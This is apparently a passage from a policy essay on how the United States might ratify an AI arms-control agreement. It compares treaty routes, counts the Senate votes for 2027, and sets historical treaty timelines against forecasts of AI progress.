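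Nuclear accidents give some idea of what to expect with AI. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had staff who could draft the texts, and nobody doubted where the fallout had come from. But neither convention limited nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, governments agreed only on a non-binding plan.

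The response to AI incidents in 2026 has been similar so far. After the break-ins that summer, the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, which resembles the convention on early notice. But Bessent responded to attacks using Chinese models by saying that American companies should keep advancing. An attack that people blame on a foreign rival may therefore speed up the race even if it frightens everyone.

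An accident is most useful to people who have already prepared a response. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that if a disaster did lead humanity to stop the race, it would probably be because people had already begun to worry about superintelligence. The test ban supports this view. American negotiators had proposed a limited ban two months before the Cuban missile crisis, so Kennedy and Khrushchev had a workable text to return to. A disaster in 2027 would probably produce rules on reporting and testing fairly quickly, but governments would find it much harder to agree on a cap in a hurry because most of the technology for checking one does not exist yet.

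### Counting the Senate of January 2027

According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. If every senator voted and all the Democrats were in favour, a treaty would need 11 Republican votes, or 13 if the Democrats ended up with only the 54 seats shown in early counts.

That number is not unusual. Twenty-nine Republicans voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, 13 for New START in 2010 and 21 for the Kigali Amendment in 2022, but only four voted for the comprehensive test ban in 1999. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast and wants strong AI laws, names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among the Republican senators who have pressed for action on AI. He also says that almost 80 percent of Republican voters want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development.

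The harder problem is that senators can vote only on a treaty that a president has submitted. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, and by then voters will have elected another third of the Senate. The count for 2027 therefore matters only if Trump changes his mind. Even if all 44 remaining Republican senators then supported his treaty, he would need 23 Democrats.

A treaty backed by President Trump may be the easiest to get through the Senate, although it is unlikely. Kreps and colleagues found that senators demand less from a president whom nobody suspects of weakness, and many Democrats already want limits on AI. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", but VOA also quotes him saying "we have to be careful".

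### Routes around the two-thirds vote

| Route | What it would need in 2027–28 | What it gains in speed | What it loses in durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Trump and 67 senators | Nothing | Least, though it may allow withdrawal |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Trump, a House majority and usually 60 senators | Needs seven fewer senators | A later Congress could repeal the law behind it |
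| Sole executive agreement | Trump alone | No vote | A successor could end it, and it gives little power over companies |
| Political commitment | Trump alone | No vote and little drafting | Either side can drop it without breaking international law |
| Framework convention with protocols | Trump and 67 senators, then usually another 67 for each protocol | Governments can sign before they agree on limits | The limits may never follow |

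By Wiblin's figures, a congressional-executive agreement would need the votes of only four Republican senators. Its other advantage is that Congress could put the agreement and the domestic rules in one bill. A cap on AI training would need new American law, and Kelley and Pevehouse found that treaties that need new law spend much longer in the Senate. Congress used this route for arms control in 1972, when it approved, by a joint resolution of both houses, a five-year agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles.

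Some senators would object to losing their special role in approving treaties. *How a Treaty Is Ratified and Shapes U.S. Foreign Agreements* (Grimsby, 2026) lists arms control among the typical uses of a treaty, and senators who opposed a cap could say that a president was bypassing them because he lacked the votes. That accusation would be harder to make if Congress had authorised the talks in advance. The clause on international agreements in the Sanders–Casar bill is a step towards such authorisation.

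Congress cannot use this route to force an agreement on an unwilling president. Trump could veto the bill, and an override would need 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Wiblin expects Democrats to have at least 250 House seats, so they would need up to 40 Republican votes there. Even after an override, the president would still conduct the negotiations.

Congress can prepare for a treaty by passing more modest measures. Wiblin thinks some of these, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft, could win 70 or more votes in the Senate. He is less sure of support for mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection. None of these measures would limit how capable AI becomes, but a country that already collects incident reports could more easily exchange them with another government. Wiblin also favours stricter export controls, which he believes would strengthen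 the American position in any talks with China, though they might equally make China more suspicious of a treaty.

A sole executive agreement would be much quicker, but a president probably could not order private companies to stop training models without authority from Congress, so he could promise China a cap and be unable to enforce it at home. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or further legislation before the government can limit American armaments in a militarily significant way, which could rule out a sole executive agreement on military AI.

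Trump and Xi have already made a political commitment, their understanding about human control of military decisions. This route suits modest steps. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of war through openness rather than limits. A cap would be harder to sustain by promise alone. The informal pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 lasted less than three years.

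A framework convention can be ratified quickly because it imposes few obligations. In October 1992 the Senate consented to a framework convention on climate change four months after President George H. W. Bush signed it. Five years later, senators voted 95 to 0 against the kind of protocol that was supposed to follow. The ozone convention led to binding limits within 30 months, but by then American industry had accepted controls.

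A framework convention can also let a president join a later agreement without a new vote. Obama used this route to take the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016. Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again. A data centre may operate for decades, so companies deciding whether to build one would have little reason to plan around a limit that changed with each president.

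### Treaty time and AI time

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites the Montreal Protocol as proof that governments can act swiftly, and climate change as a warning that they may not, even when the science is fairly clear. But governments signed the protocol 13 years after two chemists had identified the danger, so they acted swiftly only if we measure from a later date.

| Treaty | From an early warning or proposal to signature | From signature to entry into force |
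|---|---|---|
| Test ban | 9 years and 5 months after Castle Bravo | 66 days |
| Biological weapons | About 4 years after Britain's proposal | Nearly 3 years |
| Ozone | 13 years after the hypothesis | 15 months |
| Blinding lasers | 9 years after the first proposal | 2 years and 9 months |
| Comprehensive test ban | 42 years after Nehru's call for a pause | Not in force after 30 years |

For the four treaties that took effect, governments spent longer agreeing on a text than bringing it into force. This general pattern does not depend on exact dates, though the starting points are partly a matter of choice. For example, the ban on biological weapons took 47 years if counted from the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

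Suppose the open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to pause, was the equivalent of Castle Bravo. A treaty on AI would then enter into force in October 2032 at the pace of the test ban, or in 2037 at the pace of the ozone treaty.

Forecasters disagree about whether this would be soon enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that if current trends continue, AI systems could in 2027 manage tasks that take a person weeks. In May 2026 The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a roughly 60 percent chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in making its products sound powerful, but it has also asked for limits on this kind of development.

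Other forecasters expect more time. In July 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032, the same month as the imaginary treaty. In June the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, reported that its median expert expected AI to outperform leading professionals at almost all non-physical work in 2050, assuming that such AI arrives this century. The institute thinks recent test results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The forecasts also use different definitions, which explains part of the gap between 2028 and 2050.

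If Clark is right, the usual process is too slow. At the average pace that Kelley and Pevehouse found, a treaty signed on January 1, 2027 would receive the Senate's consent in late 2030. Only a political commitment or an executive agreement could be in place by 2028, and a new president could abandon either in January 2029.

If the forecasters who expect slower progress are right, governments have time for a framework convention, better inspection technology and several protocols. They would also have less reason to rush a cap based on 2026 chips, since the cap might be obsolete before it took effect. Fujimoto and Benz, citing Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that AI may change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. One way to handle this is to include rules like the Montreal Protocol's for tightening existing limits.

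Choosing a route requires some view of these forecasts, but some of the work is useful whichever forecast is right. Researchers can draft a treaty text and test inspection methods before a president wants a treaty. They would lose little if AI developed slowly, and there would be no time to start from nothing if it developed quickly.
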